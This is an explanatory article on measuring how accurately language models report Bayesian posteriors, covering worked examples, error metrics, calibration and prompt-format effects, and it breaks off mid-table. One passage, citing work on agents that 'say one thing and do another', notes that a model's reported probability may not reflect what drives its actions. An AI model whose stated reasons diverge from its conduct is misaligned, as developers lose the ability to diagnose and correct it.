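# How accurately language models report Bayesian posteriors: absolute error, rank order, calibration and use in decisions

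## Exact posteriors and reported posteriors

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People and other software now use such models to estimate probabilities, such as how likely a disease is after a positive test, or a hardware fault after a certain error message. When a question supplies evidence and asks how probable a hypothesis now is, the percentage the model gives is a *reported posterior*. If every probability the problem depends on has been specified, Bayes' rule determines the correct percentage, which is the *exact posterior*. Comparing the two is difficult because many of the questions people care about come without specified probabilities, and because a model can do well by one standard of comparison and badly by another.

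### Bayes' rule, worked once

Suppose 1% of the women in a screening programme have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and for 9% of those who do not. If a woman's result is positive, how probable is it that she has cancer?

Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, work through these same figures with counts of people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 89 also test positive. So 9 of the 98 women who test positive have cancer, which gives a posterior of a little over 9%.

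The 1% is the *prior*, the probability of the hypothesis before the new evidence. The 90% and the 9% are *likelihoods*: how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. With H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence, Bayes' rule combines them like this:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / ( P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H) )

The numerator is 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009. The denominator is the numerator plus the false positives, 0.09 × 0.99 = 0.0891, which gives 0.0981. The posterior is therefore 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.092, or 9.2%.

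Bayes' rule is much easier to apply to long chains of evidence when it is written in odds. Odds are the ratio of the probability that something is true to the probability that it is false, so a prior of 1% is odds of 1:99. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, here 90/9 = 10. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 10:99, which is a probability of 10/109, again 9.2%. Arbital's *High-speed intro to Bayes's rule* proves this form in one line by showing that the overall probability of the evidence appears on both sides of the ratio and cancels. The evidence affects the posterior only through the likelihood ratio, so a positive result from a test that detects only 50% of the sick and is positive for 5% of the healthy would give this woman the same 9.2%.

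Now she takes a second, independent test with the same error rates, and it is positive too. The odds go up tenfold again.

| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1:99 | 1.0% | −4.60 |
| One positive test | 10:99 | 9.2% | −2.29 |
| Two positive tests | 100:99 | 50.3% | 0.01 |

The last column gives the natural logarithm of the odds. On that scale Bayes' rule is addition, and every positive test adds 2.30. The first positive test raises the probability by 8 percentage points and the second by 41, which is one reason people find the answers surprising. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* (Binder, Krauss and colleagues, 2018) describes an older study that gave physicians a nearly identical mammogram problem. The correct answer was 7.8%, but most of the physicians put it between 70% and 80%.

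The second step assumes that the two tests are independent given the woman's true state, which means that among healthy women, a false alarm on the first test does not make a false alarm on the second more likely. Binder and colleagues need the same assumption for their own problem, in which a positive mammogram followed by a positive ultrasound scan brings the probability to about 51%. If a benign cyst would cause a false alarm on both tests, the second positive result multiplies the odds by less than 10. If the second result is only a photocopy of the first report, it leaves the odds unchanged and her probability stays at 9.2%.

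The cases in between also have exact answers if we specify how the errors depend on each other. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) computed them in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* for reports that are each correct 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as 3 independent reports when their errors are unrelated, 1.70 when the correlation between the reports' being correct is 0.3, 1.27 when it is 0.6, and 1 when the reports are copies. Starting from even odds, the posterior is 86.5% when the errors are unrelated and 65% when the reports are copies.

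### What the reported number is, and what it is not

A reported posterior is text, such as "9%", that the model generates by the same process as the rest of its reply. Two other numbers closely resemble it, and mixing up the three makes the literature confusing to read.

One is the *token probability*, which a language model assigns to every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. The probability of a phrase is the product of its token probabilities. If a model writes "9%" as its estimate for the patient after assigning the token "9" a probability of 0.6, the 0.6 is the probability that "9" comes next in the text.

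The gap remains even when the phrase names the hypothesis itself. Dixon (2026), in *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels*, gives an invented hospital triage example in which two prompts contain the same evidence in different words. After one prompt, the model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.38 and "immediate escalation" 0.17; after the other, it gives them 0.20 and 0.35. The wordings that mean "urgent" add up to 0.55 in both cases, while the posterior for an urgent case, computed by a separate statistical model of the evidence, is 0.60. The discrepancy was much larger in one of Dixon's experiments with descriptions of financial markets. The phrase probabilities of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, put 99.7% on one market state, while the reference posterior put 94% on a different one. Dixon attributes the error to two phrases in the prompt whose literal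 meaning suggested the wrong state, whereas the reference model weighed all five pieces of evidence together with the prior.

The other quantity easily confused with a posterior is *confidence in an answer*. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical question answering, defines this as the probability that the answer the model has just given is correct. It distinguishes this from the likelihood of the answer's text, since a wrong line of reasoning can make the model very likely to produce a wrong answer. In the screening example, a model could reply "9.2%" and add that it is 99% sure of its arithmetic. The 9.2% is the probability of cancer, while the 99% is the model's confidence in its reply. The two kinds of probability are equivalent only when the question has a yes-or-no answer, so a model that says "no cancer" with 90.8% confidence has in effect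 reported a posterior of 9.2%. Much published work on the "confidence" of language models uses quiz questions with right and wrong answers, and its findings do not automatically apply to updating on evidence.

Researchers measure confidence both as a number the model states and as a score they compute from token probabilities. The computed score can change greatly with the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, though the share of correct answers was the same.

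Many authors call the reported number a "belief" without making any claim about an inner state. In *BASIL*, a study of models' tendency to agree with their users, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) use "belief" for whatever probability a model gives when asked for one, and treat it as a commitment in the model's observable behaviour. Dixon similarly disclaims any access to a model's "true belief" in a companion paper, *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026).

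### Three yardsticks

When an experimenter specifies the whole problem, the exact posterior can be computed for each case. Shao and colleagues built small problems of this kind, in which a hidden fact is true or false, with a prior of 25%, 50% or 75%, and two sources give three reports each. The prompt states the prior, how reliable the reports are, which ones share a source and how strongly their errors are correlated. Six yes-or-no reports can form only 64 patterns, so a short program can compute the exact posterior for each. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, did something similar with invented protein classes and laboratory tests, so that models could not benefit from memorised facts about real proteins.

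Comparing a reported posterior with the exact one gives every answer an error with a size and a direction. Since the prompt contains everything the calculation needs, any error is the model's, whether it misread the problem, misweighed a piece of evidence or made an arithmetic mistake. The comparison doesn't test whether the model could have supplied the 1% and the 9% unaided, which is most of the job in practice. The posterior is also exact only for the problem as stated, so if the 9% false-positive rate comes from a younger population than the patient's, 9.2% is the wrong probability for her.

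**A posterior from the model's own numbers.** Most questions have no specification, so Atwell and colleagues ask the model for the probability of the outcome, the probability of the evidence if the outcome happens, and the probability of the evidence if it does not. They combine the three answers using Bayes' rule and compare the result with the posterior the model states when asked directly. The method needs no true answer, so it works for moral judgments and forecasts of how a conversation will end.

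This comparison tests only whether a model's reported posterior is consistent with its own prior and likelihoods. Suppose a model puts the prior for breast cancer at 5%, the test's true positive rate at 80% and its false positive rate at 20%, which together imply a posterior of 17.4%. The model passes if it reports 17%, even though all three inputs are wrong and the exact posterior is 9.2%. It fails if it reports the correct 9.2%, perhaps because it has seen this textbook problem many times.

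The probabilities a model reports as inputs to Bayes' rule can also be too coarse for the calculation. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and one as a nurse, and that one of the two had recently performed surgery. In 99–100% of trials the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly 0%. Taken literally, that makes the likelihood ratio infinite and the implied posterior 100%, whatever the prior. Claude typically reported a posterior of 95% when asked for it before the likelihoods, and reported 100% in all 210 sessions when asked for it afterwards. The 95% is inconsistent with the stated likelihoods, but it is the more sensible answer if "0%" was rounded from a very small share.

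Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of logically connected events. When they asked in separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule they tried. Violations were far rarer when they asked within one conversation. Inconsistency may therefore partly reflect whether the experimenter asked for the component probabilities in one conversation or several.

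**Outcomes.** The remaining option is to wait and see what happens. Nobody needs to specify a prior or a likelihood, which makes this the natural test for forecasts about the real world. A single outcome settles very little, though: a woman with a 9.2% posterior who turns out to have cancer does not show that the 9.2% was wrong. Shao and colleagues give the relation between outcomes and exact posteriors as an equation. Write q for the reported posterior, b for the exact one, and Y for the outcome, 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. Then, on average,

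(q − Y)² = b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

This follows from writing q − Y as (q − b) + (b − Y). Once the evidence is fixed, b − Y averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes when the sum is squared and averaged. The average square of b − Y is b(1 − b), which is noise that no report can remove. For the woman with one positive test, it is 0.083. A report of 80% adds 0.50 to that, an error that is noticeable after a handful of patients. A report of 15% adds 0.003, and it takes about a hundred women with positive tests before the share with cancer is clearly different from 15%.

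Comparing reports with outcomes also does little to show why the reports are wrong. Reports that are consistently too high could come from an inflated prior, an inflated likelihood ratio or bad arithmetic. A model that reports 1% for every woman, whatever her test result, matches the frequency of cancer in the programme perfectly, so good calibration does not guarantee accuracy in individual cases. A report can also miss the exact posterior yet do better against outcomes, if the model used true information that the specification left out. Filbry and colleagues call the comparison with outcomes "external and orthogonal" to the question of whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another.

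### When software acts on the number

Programs increasingly act on the percentages that models report, and so do models working as agents that choose their own next steps. An error that may be harmless in a chat window can then lead to the wrong action. After one positive mammogram, a 9.2% probability of cancer is a reason to order another test, but an agent that reports 80% may go straight to treatment, and one that reports 1% may end the follow-up. These systems often use a threshold rule, acting once the probability passes a fixed value.

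Filbry and colleagues point out that an agent also uses its current probabilities to choose its next experiment, so an early error affects what it learns later. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites control theory results, dating back to 1965, showing that Bayesian updating permits optimal control even when the controller can observe only part of its environment. Dixon proposes that deployed software should use a model-derived posterior only within the range of cases where someone has validated it, and should otherwise abstain, look for more evidence or call in a person.

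A developer may also want the reported posterior to find out why an agent misbehaved. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical agent that fails to ask its patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be treating questions as a burden on the patient, and the two faults need different fixes. The developer can use the reported posterior to distinguish them only if it reflects what drives the agent's choices. Yamin and colleagues warn that it may instead be text unconnected to anything else the model does.

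## What mean absolute error, rank order and calibration each measure

Suppose a model reports a posterior in each of N cases. In case i, qᵢ is the report, bᵢ is the exact posterior and Yᵢ is the outcome, coded 1 or 0. Researchers summarize these numbers with one or two measures.

The *mean absolute error* is the average distance between the reported and the exact posterior:

mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |qᵢ − bᵢ|

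If the mean absolute error is 0.10, the reports are off by 10 percentage points on average. The error has to be measured against exact posteriors rather than outcomes, because measuring it against outcomes rewards reports that are too extreme. For the woman whose exact posterior after one positive mammogram is 9.2%, a report of 9.2% is on average 0.167 away from the outcome (1 if she has cancer, 0 if she does not). A report of 0% is only 0.092 away on average, because she probably does not have cancer. Rounding every probability to the nearer of 0 and 1 therefore minimizes the expected absolute distance from outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability she holds. Absolute distance from the outcome is not strictly proper,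 although squared distance is.

*Rank order* concerns only which cases get higher reports than which others. The usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the cases once by exact posterior and once by report, and let dᵢ be the difference between the two ranks of case i. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (N(N² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the exact posteriors and the ranks of the reports, with tied cases sharing their average rank. It is 1 when the orders agree and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If the exact posteriors are 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%, reports of 96%, 97%, 98% and 99% have ρ = 1 and a mean absolute error of 0.95. Reports of 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% have ρ = −1 and a mean absolute error of 0.02.

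*Calibration error* compares reports with frequencies. Group the cases by report, so that nₖ cases share the report rₖ, and let fₖ be the share of them in which the hypothesis is true. Then

calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) |rₖ − fₖ|

When the reports take many values, researchers sort them into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average report in each bin with how often the predicted outcome occurred. Most papers call the result "expected calibration error", or ECE.

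Last, the *Brier score*, which Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between report and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (qᵢ − Yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared differences for both answers, "yes" and "no", which doubles the score, so readers may need to halve the scores from some papers before comparing them with others.

### Four kinds of case

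The table shows how four invented models would score on four equally common kinds of case, with exact posteriors of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. There are enough cases of each kind that chance doesn't affect the scores. The top row shows the exact posteriors for comparison.

| Model | Reports | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.150 |
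| Hedging | 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.175 |
| Two-level | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Shuffled | 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.240 |
| Constant | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.30 | undefined | 0 | 0.250 |

The hedging model ranks every case correctly, but its estimates are too close to 0.5. It would be the best of the four for deciding which patients a clinic should see first. Someone who took its estimates at face value would do worse than with the two-level model, which gives the same estimate for posteriors of 0.1 and 0.3 but is never off by more than 0.1.

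Three of the four models are perfectly calibrated, including one that has no information. When the shuffled model reports 40%, the hypothesis is true 40% of the time, and when it reports 60%, the hypothesis is true 60% of the time. Yet it gives cases with a correct posterior of 0.3 a higher probability than cases with one of 0.7. Calibration guarantees that the hypothesis is true more often in the group with higher reports, but individual cases from the two groups can still be ranked in the wrong order.

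Where researchers have outcomes but no exact posteriors, they often measure ranking by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the hypothesis is true got a higher report than a randomly chosen case in which it is false, counting ties as half. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses that the AUROC measures ranking and not whether the reported probabilities are meaningful. Its ceiling can be below 1, because a case with a posterior of 0.9 sometimes turns out false and one with a posterior of 0.1 sometimes turns out true. In the table, the exact posteriors and the hedging model both have an AUROC of 0.85, so a value below 1 doesn't show that a model has misordered the cases.

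Real systems can also predict better than others while being worse calibrated. Nguyen and O'Connor (2015), in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*, trained two older kinds of text classifier to predict whether a tweet had contained a smiley. Naive Bayes had a slightly higher F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) than logistic regression, 73.8% against 72.9%. But its root-mean-square calibration error was also higher, at 0.105 against 0.041. Naive Bayes treats every word as independent evidence, so it double-counts information that words share, and earlier work had blamed this assumption for part of its poor calibration.

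### Why calibration error cannot exceed mean absolute error

In every row of the table, the calibration error is no larger than the mean absolute error. This always holds if the exact posterior bᵢ is the true conditional probability in the scored population, meaning that the hypothesis is true in a share bᵢ of all cases with the same evidence as case i.

Collect all the cases in which the model reported some value q. The share of them in which the hypothesis is true equals the average of their exact posteriors. So the group's gap between report and frequency is the absolute value of the average of q − b. Its contribution to the mean absolute error is the average of |q − b|. The first can't be larger than the second, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the first and add up in the second. Averaging over all the groups gives

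calibration error = E | E[q − b | q] | ≤ E |q − b| = mean absolute error

where E stands for an average and E[ … | q] for an average over cases with the same report. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, a paper on small models that hand hard tasks to larger ones, proves the inequality this way. Shaikh's practical conclusion is that a large calibration error shows there is a problem, but a small one does not show that the reports are safe to use.

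The converse fails because errors can cancel. The two-level model reports 0.2 for cases with posteriors of 0.1 and 0.3, so it is 0.1 too high on half of them and 0.1 too low on the other half. The two measures are equal only when all the errors within each group of identical reports have the same sign. The hedging model meets this condition because each of its reports belongs to one kind of case.

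Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give a medical example. A calibrated classifier assigns a cancer risk of 60% to a group of people, and 60% of them have cancer. But the group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20% do. They found papers that defined calibrated scores as the true posterior probabilities, and others that defined both correctly but then assumed that calibrated scores were close to the true probabilities.

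Calibration depends on how much information the forecaster uses, which is the main point of *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026). A doctor who has seen only the first of two positive mammograms should report a 9.2% probability of cancer, and a colleague who has seen both should report 50.3%. Both doctors can be perfectly calibrated while they disagree about the same woman. An exact posterior uses all the relevant information in the prompt, so comparing a language model's answer with it shows directly how much of that information the model failed to use.

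The proof holds only if the reference posterior is correct. Suppose a researcher takes 9.2% as exact for women with a positive mammogram, but the test's false-positive rate in the population that supplies the outcomes is 5%, not 9%. The true posterior is then 15.4%, so a model that reports 9.2% has a mean absolute error of zero against the reference but a calibration error of 0.062. A reference computed from a model's own prior and likelihoods can also be wrong in this way. Atwell and colleagues reduce this risk by adjusting the model's stated priors to fit observed frequencies before applying Bayes' rule, but the likelihoods are still the model's own, so the resulting posterior may still not match any observed frequency.

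### Rare cases

A model can have a small mean absolute error and still make large errors on the few cases that matter. For example, the model discussed earlier reports 1% for every woman in the screening programme. About 90% of the women test negative, and their exact posterior is 0.1%. The rest test positive, and their exact posterior is 9.2%. The model's mean absolute error is 1.6 percentage points across all the women but 8.2 points among those who test positive.

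A model that reports 0.1% for everyone has a mean absolute error of 0.9 points, lower than that of the model that reports 1%, even though its report is far from correct for every woman who tests positive. This is because the constant report with the lowest mean absolute error is the median exact posterior, which here belongs to a woman who tested negative.

A mean absolute error is hard to interpret without a baseline. *OpenEstimate* (2025), a benchmark in which language models estimate real-world statistics, divides the model's mean absolute error by the error of a simple statistical estimate. For posteriors, the obvious baseline is the error from reporting the prior unchanged. An error of 0.015 would be excellent in the four-case table, where the baseline is 0.30, but barely an improvement in the screening programme, where it is 0.016. Reporting the error separately for each kind of evidence,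 such as positive and negative tests, also helps.

### Small samples and bins

Another difficulty is that even a perfectly calibrated model will seem to have some calibration error when the error is estimated from outcomes. Suppose a model reports a 50% chance of heads for each of ten tosses of a fair coin. The share of heads will differ from half by 0.12 on average, and this difference counts as calibration error even though the reports are perfect. With 1,000 tosses, the average difference falls to 0.013.

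*The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, measured how calibration error varies with sample size by drawing 100 random subsets of each size from a 771-item test set. The average calibration error was 0.263 with 50 items and 0.240 with 500. The standard deviation between subsets fell from 0.038 to 0.008, but part of that drop is artificial because any two subsets of 500 items overlap heavily.

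Binning can also lower the estimated calibration error. If all of the hedging model's reports go into a single bin, the average report and the frequency are both 0.5, so the measured calibration error falls from 0.15 to 0. Wide bins let errors cancel, while narrow bins contain few cases, so their averages vary more by chance. Nguyen and O'Connor call how to choose bin size fairly a major unsolved issue. They give every bin the same number of cases instead of the same width, which avoids nearly empty bins in the middle of the scale.

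Calibration error is harder to measure for language models because they favour round numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered the multiple-choice test MMLU and mostly gave its confidence as 90, 95 or 100. Using 20 bins instead of 10 changed its calibration error by up to about 13% of its value, even though the answers were the same. When a model uses only a few distinct numbers, grouping answers by the exact number is simpler and avoids having to choose bins.

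Several methods correct for chance. One subtracts from each bin's squared gap an estimate of the gap that chance alone would produce. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that without such a correction, a statistical test will reject well-calibrated models too often. The bias may not cancel when models are compared, because the overestimate can differ from one model to another (*Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, 2019). *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) proposes reading the E in ECE as "estimated" rather than "expected", since the published value is not an expectation.

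If the problem is fully specified, a better solution is to replace the observed frequency in each group with the average exact posterior, which has the same expected value without the noise from individual outcomes. In the coin example, the average exact posterior is 50% for any number of tosses, and the measured error is zero.

One common variant of calibration error can be zero even when every reported posterior is wrong. It compares the model's confidence in its favoured answer with how often that answer is right, so a reported posterior of 20% counts as 80% confidence in "no". Suppose a model reports 20% when the true posterior is 10%, and equally often reports 80% when the true posterior is 70%. Each report is 10 points too high. But the model's "no" answers are right 90% of the time and its "yes" answers 70% of the time, so its answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time overall,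 and this calibration error is zero.

### The Brier score, calibration and refinement

The Brier score is sensitive to every kind of error discussed so far, because its expected value depends on how far each report is from the exact posterior. Averaging the equation from the previous section over all cases gives

Brier score = average of b(1 − b) + average of (q − b)²

The first term is the exact posterior's score, which is 0.150 in the four-case table. A model's *excess Brier score* is the amount by which its score exceeds this, and it equals the mean squared distance between reported and exact posteriors. The hedging model's excess is 0.175 − 0.150 = 0.025, the average of the squared distances 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04.

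The first term is usually unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 might have the best possible probabilities, if the outcomes are that unpredictable, or bad ones, if the outcomes are nearly certain. A researcher who knows the exact posteriors can tell which is the case.

The square root of the excess is never smaller than the mean absolute error, because squaring gives extra weight to large errors. Together with the earlier inequality, this puts the mean absolute error between two other quantities:

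calibration error ≤ mean absolute error ≤ √(excess Brier score)

The three numbers are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.158 for the hedging model, and 0, 0.30 and 0.316 for the constant model. Shaikh uses the right-hand inequality to put an upper bound on how much money an agent can lose by acting on its reports.

Meteorologists worked out decades ago how to divide a Brier score into parts. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) introduced the version that became standard. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas and a short derivation. With f̄ for the overall frequency of the event,

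Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(rₖ − fₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f̄)²

uncertainty = f̄(1 − f̄)

Reliability is calibration error computed with squared differences instead of absolute ones, and zero is best. Resolution measures how far the frequencies in the different groups are from the overall frequency, and higher is better. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the overall frequency.

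| Model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.175 |
| Two-level | 0 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| Shuffled | 0 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Siegert derives the parts of the Brier score by replacing each report with the frequency of the event among cases given that report. Reliability is the resulting improvement in the score. The formulas stop being useful when every report in the data occurs only once. Each group then has one member, so its frequency is 0 or 1 and the replacement scores a perfect zero. The formula therefore attributes the entire Brier score to poor reliability, however good the forecasts are. Binning avoids this, but the three parts of a binned score may no longer add up to the original score.

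DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, use the word *refinement* for what separates one calibrated forecaster from another. In their example, forecasters give a probability of rain every day. One who always gives the long-run frequency of rain is well calibrated, but they call such a forecaster "clearly useless". Forecaster A is at least as refined as forecaster B if blurring A's forecasts at random, without looking at the weather, could produce forecasts with the same statistics as B's. A forecaster who always gives the same probability is the least refined, and one who gives only 0% or 100% and is always right is the most refined. The two-level model's reports are a blurred version of the exact posteriors, since we get them by merging 0.1 with 0.3 and 0.7 with 0.9.

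Some pairs of calibrated forecasters can't be ranked by refinement, because neither forecaster's predictions are a blurred version of the other's. DeGroot and Fienberg show that any strictly proper score ranks all calibrated forecasters, and that it favors the more refined forecaster whenever refinement can rank the pair. The score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part. For the Brier score, the refinement part is uncertainty minus resolution.

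Averaging two calibrated forecasters can produce a miscalibrated forecast. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster says 100% before every rainy day and 0% before every dry one, and another always says 50%. Both are calibrated, but their average is 75% before every rainy day, when it should be 100%, and 25% before every dry one, when it should be 0%.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado divide the excess Brier score into a part due to miscalibration and a part due to lost information, which they call *grouping*. The hedging model's excess of 0.025 is all miscalibration, so anyone who knew how its reports correspond to the exact posteriors could recover them by changing 0.3 to 0.1, 0.4 to 0.3 and so on. The two-level model's excess of 0.010 is all grouping, which recalibration cannot undo because the model reports 0.2 for cases with different posteriors. The hedging model is therefore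 in one sense more informative, even though its error is larger.

Gneiting and Raftery say a forecaster should aim to make forecasts as *sharp* as possible, meaning with probabilities concentrated near 0 and 1, while keeping them calibrated. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so it is useless without calibration. Reports of 0.01, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.99 in the four cases are sharper than the exact posteriors, but their mean absolute error and calibration error are both 0.19.

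### Percentage points or odds

All these measures treat a difference of two percentage points the same wherever it occurs on the scale, which is a mistake for some purposes. Suppose one model reports 0.52 when the exact posterior is 0.50, and another reports 0.021 when it is 0.001. Both are off by 0.02, but the first model's odds are wrong by a factor of 1.08 and the second's by a factor of 21.

The *log-odds error* measures this difference:

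log-odds error = | ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(b/(1 − b)) |

The error in log odds is 0.08 for the first model and 3.06 for the second. One positive mammogram adds 2.30 to the log odds of cancer, so the second model's error is larger than that effect.

The log-odds scale suits the study of updating because Bayes' rule is addition on it. Apart from arithmetic slips, the signed error in the posterior log odds is the error in the prior plus the error in the evidence, so the two can cancel. Suppose a model starts from a prior of 2% instead of 1% and treats a positive mammogram as multiplying the odds by 5 instead of 10. It will report 9.3%, when the correct answer is 9.2%, and a researcher who sees only the final number will miss both errors.

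Log odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, and models do report those values. Researchers replace 0% with a small positive number, but the choice of number can dominate the results. When the exact posterior is 1% and the model reports 0%, the log-odds error is 2.3 if they replace 0% with 0.1%, and 9.2 if they replace it with one in a million. Rounding causes a similar but milder problem. A model that answers in whole percentages and never reports zero must report at least 1% for a one-in-a-thousand event, which overstates the odds at least tenfold.

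I would not expect one scale to serve every purpose.

### Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Many studies publish neither kind of error and give a *divergence* instead, which is a measure of how different two probability distributions are. A divergence is convenient when there are more than two hypotheses, because it combines the errors on all of them into one number. With only two, the *Kullback–Leibler* or KL divergence of the report from the exact posterior is

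KL = b ln(b/q) + (1 − b) ln((1 − b)/(1 − q))

Another strictly proper score is the *log score*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Reporting q when the truth is b makes the log score worse on average by the KL divergence, KL(b‖q). Gneiting and Raftery show that squared distance plays the same role for the Brier score.

Like the log-odds error, KL divergence is much more sensitive near the ends of the scale. Reporting 0.52 for 0.50 gives a KL of 0.0008, while reporting 0.021 for 0.001 gives 0.017, about 21 times as much. Swapping the exact posterior and the report in the second example raises KL to 0.044, because the report now gives far too little probability to an event that happens about 2% of the time. If the model reports 0% for something that can happen, KL is infinite. Nguyen and O'Connor chose squared error over the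 log score's equivalent partly to avoid this.

A small mean KL guarantees a small mean absolute error. By Pinsker's inequality, the mean absolute error is at most the square root of half the mean KL, so a mean KL of 0.02 means that the reports are off by at most 10 percentage points on average. The reverse is not true, because one report of 0% can make the mean KL infinite while hardly changing the mean absolute error.

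The *Jensen–Shannon* divergence avoids the infinities by comparing each distribution with the midpoint between them. With m = (b + q)/2,

JS = ½ KL(b from m) + ½ KL(q from m)

where each KL is the loss from reporting m when the first number is the truth. The result is the same if b and q swap places, and it is never more than ln 2, or about 0.69. One way to understand it is to imagine that someone picks either the exact or the reported probability by a fair coin toss and draws one outcome from it. JS is the amount of information that the outcome gives, on average, about which of the two they picked.

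A small Jensen–Shannon divergence can correspond to a large error in the reported probability. Dixon fitted a procedure for recovering exact posteriors from the probabilities that models give to phrases, and its mean Jensen–Shannon divergence on new cases was near 0.04. In a problem with two hypotheses, a divergence of 0.04 corresponds to a report of about 77% when the exact posterior is 50%, or about 15% when it is 1%.

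Those conversions assume natural logarithms. Some authors use logarithms to base 2, and some take the square root of the divergence and call it the Jensen–Shannon distance. If the exact posterior is 50%, a value of 0.04 corresponds to a report of about 73% if it is a divergence in base 2, and about 56% if it is a distance calculated with natural logarithms.

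## How the way of asking changes the reported number

An experimenter can get several different numbers from the same model on the same evidence, and the differences between them can be larger than the errors under study. Every measure in the previous section uses only one report, q, for each case.

For the woman with one positive mammogram, the exact posterior probability of cancer is 9.2%. The direct method of getting a model's estimate is to ask for a percentage and read the number in the reply. This works with any model, including one that reasons at length before it answers.

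Alternatively, the experimenter can ask "Does she have cancer?" and look up the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its next token. "Yes" and "yes" are different tokens, so the experimenter has to add their probabilities, then exclude the probability given to other words and rescale the totals for yes and no. Many services return only the most probable tokens, so the probability of each of the others is unknown, not zero. In Dixon's example, a service returns phrases with probabilities of 55% and 25% for two of four states. The other 20% could belong to the remaining two states in any proportion.

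An experimenter who has no access to token probabilities can ask the yes-or-no question many times and count the answers. If the model's long-run share of "yes" answers is 9.2%, 100 runs estimate it with a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, and 400 runs halve that error. But the share may not be a posterior. A model that correctly computes a posterior of 9.2% could reasonably answer "no" every time, because "no" is more probable, and the share would then be 0%.

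With more than two hypotheses, the experimenter can ask for the whole distribution at once, or ask about each hypothesis separately and rescale the answers to add up to 100%. Filbry and colleagues did both. In their protein task, the model gave one distribution over eight classes. In their game of 20 Questions about animals, they asked whether each candidate animal fitted all the answers so far, then rescaled. In this game they read token probabilities for models without reasoning and written numbers for reasoning models, so part of the difference between the two groups could come from the answer format.

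### One model, two readings

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?*, read the same model both ways. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, 160 texts with its reasoning mode turned off. Each text had three possible labels, only one of them correct. For example, one label might be that a second sentence follows from the first, and another that the two sentences contradict each other. For each label X, they asked whether the label is X and, separately, whether it is not X. This gave 480 pairs of probabilities, and the two probabilities in each pair should add up to 1.

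| | Token probability | Written number |
|---|---|---|
| Average sum of the pair | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with "no" favoured both times | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs with "yes" favoured both times | 4 | 47 |

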